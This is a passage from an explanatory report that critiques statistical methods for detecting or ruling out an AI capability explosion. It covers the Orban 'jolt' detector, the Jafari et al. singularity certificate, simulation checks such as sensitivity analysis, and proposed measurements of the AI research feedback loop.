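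### A detector for "jolts"

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) tests a detector meant to recognise an explosion from the shape of a capability curve. It looks for a "jolt", or a positive third derivative, which means that the curve's acceleration is increasing.

Orban generated artificial series with exponential, logistic and jolting growth and added different amounts of noise. His program smoothed each series and estimated its derivatives. It then looked for jolts by combining a measure of peaks, a comparison with expected patterns and the length of the episode.

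| Noise | Jolts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% |
| High | 85% | 15% |

The detector would be less reliable in use than these rates suggest. If one real series in ten had a jolt, only 39 per cent of its alarms would be correct at high noise, and 68 per cent at low noise. The results also combine false alarms on exponential and logistic series, so they don't show how often the detector mistakes ordinary exponential growth for a jolt.

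That confusion is a serious risk, because a positive third derivative is a poor definition of super-exponential growth. Every growing exponential has one, and so does a logistic curve below 21 per cent of its ceiling and again above 79 per cent, where growth is levelling off. The curve (1 + 0.025t)⁴, which solves the power law with r = 0.75 and k = 0.1, has one too, although it grows more slowly than an exponential. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative doesn't guarantee shrinking doubling times, but keeps it as his criterion.

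He also defines a ratio that would work better in principle. The ratio is capability times its third derivative, divided by the product of its first two derivatives. For a power law this equals 2r − 1, so it is 0 for r = 0.5, 1 for an exponential and 2 for r = 1.5. A detector could therefore test whether the ratio is above 1.

Noise would still be a problem, because estimating a third derivative means taking differences three times, which amplifies measurement error. For four measurements of e^(0.1t), taken one unit of time apart starting at t = 0, the third difference is about 0.0012. If each measurement has a random error of 1 per cent, the error in the third difference is roughly 40 times the third difference itself. Smoothing over a longer period reduces the error but can make a sudden jump look like gradual acceleration.

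Orban used no real AI data and says that his hypothesis still needs empirical validation. His simulations show that the detector can recognise the kinds of curve he generated, but they are not evidence that AI progress contains jolts.

### Certifying that growth is safe

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, make a more ambitious proposal. They want companies and regulators to use records of benchmark scores, electricity and data to "certify" that no singularity is coming. Their test has four steps:

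1. Turn the benchmark results into a capability score and calculate how fast it rises.
2. Over a moving window, estimate by what percentage the speed rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. This is the exponent r of the power law.
3. Test whether r is above 1 by more than chance would explain.
4. Check whether growth stays below a ceiling calculated from power, cooling, memory and bandwidth.

The framework treats a singularity as possible if r is clearly above 1 and the ceiling isn't limiting growth. It rules one out if growth stays below a suitable ceiling and the test doesn't find that r is above 1.

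The main flaw is that the tests treat a failure to show that r is above 1 as proof that it isn't. Suppose the estimate of r is 1.2 with a standard error of 0.2. The usual one-sided test can't reject the hypothesis that r is 1 or less, so the growth passes that part of the test, although the best estimate implies a singularity. Noisier data make a pass more likely. Jafari and colleagues describe their tests as conservative, but a conservative test would require the data to show that r is below 1. One version in the paper comes closer by putting a confidence limit on an upper estimate.

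Such a test would need a lot of data if the exponent is near the threshold. Suppose the measured speeds scatter by about 30 per cent around the trend while capability rises between five- and sixfold. By the paper's formula, detecting an exponent of 1.5 with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of success would take about 9 independent observations. Detecting an exponent of 1.1 would take more than 220, far more than the number of models AI companies release in a few years.

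The paper also claims that the estimate of r doesn't depend on the units of the capability score, or on any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order. Ord's logarithm example contradicts this, because exponential growth has an r of 1 and its logarithm, which is linear, has an r of 0. Even moving the zero point changes r. If capability goes from 1 to 2 while its speed doubles, r is 1. If we add 10 to every score, capability goes from 11 to 12 for the same doubling, and r comes out at about 8, which might set off an alarm even though the system hasn't changed.

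The part about physical ceilings is sounder. If the rate of progress never exceeds the available processing multiplied by a factor that grows no faster than capability, a singularity is impossible while processing stays finite. Power and bandwidth limit processing, but the factor depends on how much more a better system gets out of each operation, which is the main point in dispute. Any estimate of that factor over a limited range is again open to Ord's objection.

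The conditional theorems use standard mathematics and are useful for showing what someone would need to prove. The certificate deserves little weight because Jafari and colleagues don't apply it to real AI data and leave out the proofs meant to show its robustness to errors.

### How modellers check a simulation

A good match with one curve may prove little, so modellers need other ways to test a simulation. In sensitivity analysis, they change the assumptions and check which results still hold. Burtsev varied the strength of feedback, the growth of difficulty, and k, the parameter in his model that sets how sharply the transmitted share rises with capability.

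His weak scenario is close to the boundary between self-amplifying and fading growth. Its reproduction number peaks at 1.06. Raising difficulty by 10 per cent lowers the peak to 0.96, and halving k lowers it to 0.88. Either change switches the scenario's label from self-amplifying to fading, although the capability curve changes only gradually. Modellers should also change several inputs together, because a result may hold under each change alone but fail when two occur at once, as the forecast in Kwa's eight-parameter model did.

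Repeating a simulation shows how much its result depends on chance. When 7 of 10 runs exploded in the simulation by Steel and colleagues, the true probability of an explosion could have been anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. If 700 of 1,000 runs had exploded, the range would have been about 67 to 73 per cent.

Modellers can test the growth rule by fitting versions of the simulation with different rules to the same data. Holding back the latest measurements to test each version's predictions helps, since exponential and hyperbolic curves differ most in their predictions about the future. Modellers can also generate artificial data from each version, with the same gaps and noise as the real record, and check how often their method selects the version that produced the data. If it selects the exponential version half the time when the true curve is hyperbolic, its result on real data is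 very weak evidence.

Modellers can also check whether a model reproduces patterns that they didn't use to fit it, which ecologists call pattern-oriented modelling. Suppose a modeller assumes that an AI system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, and fits this simple model to the 50 per cent horizon. The model then predicts that this horizon will be 3.1 times as long as the 80 per cent horizon. Metavert gives horizons of 12 hours and 1.5 hours for the best public AI models of early 2026, a ratio of 8. Both figures are very uncertain, but METR finds that the ratio stays roughly constant as AI models improve, so the mismatch is probably real. The simple model could fit the growth of the 50 per cent horizon perfectly and still be wrong about how AI systems fail.

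The horizons at 50 and 80 per cent success can also give different impressions of the trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at 50 per cent and on or slightly below it at 80 per cent. A simulation of acceleration should be able to reproduce both results.

### Measurements that would separate the regimes

Direct measurements of the feedback loop, which Burtsev recommends, would help more than another point on a capability curve.

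| Quantity | One way to measure it | What it would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Generation time | Time from a discovery to a successor that uses it in research | Whether the loop is speeding up or nearing a minimum |
| Realised gain | Output of similar research teams using older and newer AI | Whether better AI still speeds up research |
| Rising difficulty | Progress by similar teams on successive systems, with the same AI and budget | Whether further gains are getting more expensive |
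| Outside inputs | Growth in staff and computing power | How much acceleration would occur without feedback |
| Transfer between laboratories | Share of one laboratory's gains that others reproduce | Whether a loop runs across the industry |

Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. A stable minimum would be strong evidence against a singularity, though a fall in these times would not prove that one is coming.

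Realised gain is harder to measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the code was of similar quality and length, coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive under every economic model he tried. He notes that others at METR disagree. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and pointed out that people answer such questions inaccurately. Experiments that randomly assign people to older or newer AI would give better evidence, but would still miss delays elsewhere in the company.

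These measurements would also have to be precise, because the regime depends on the ratio of realised gain to difficulty. If realised gain were between 2 and 4 and difficulty between 2 and 3, Burtsev's reproduction number could be anywhere from 0.67 to 2, so the loop might be fading or strongly self-amplifying. Repeating the measurements over several generations would narrow the range and show whether the ratio was rising, but if each generation took half a year, four rounds would take two years.
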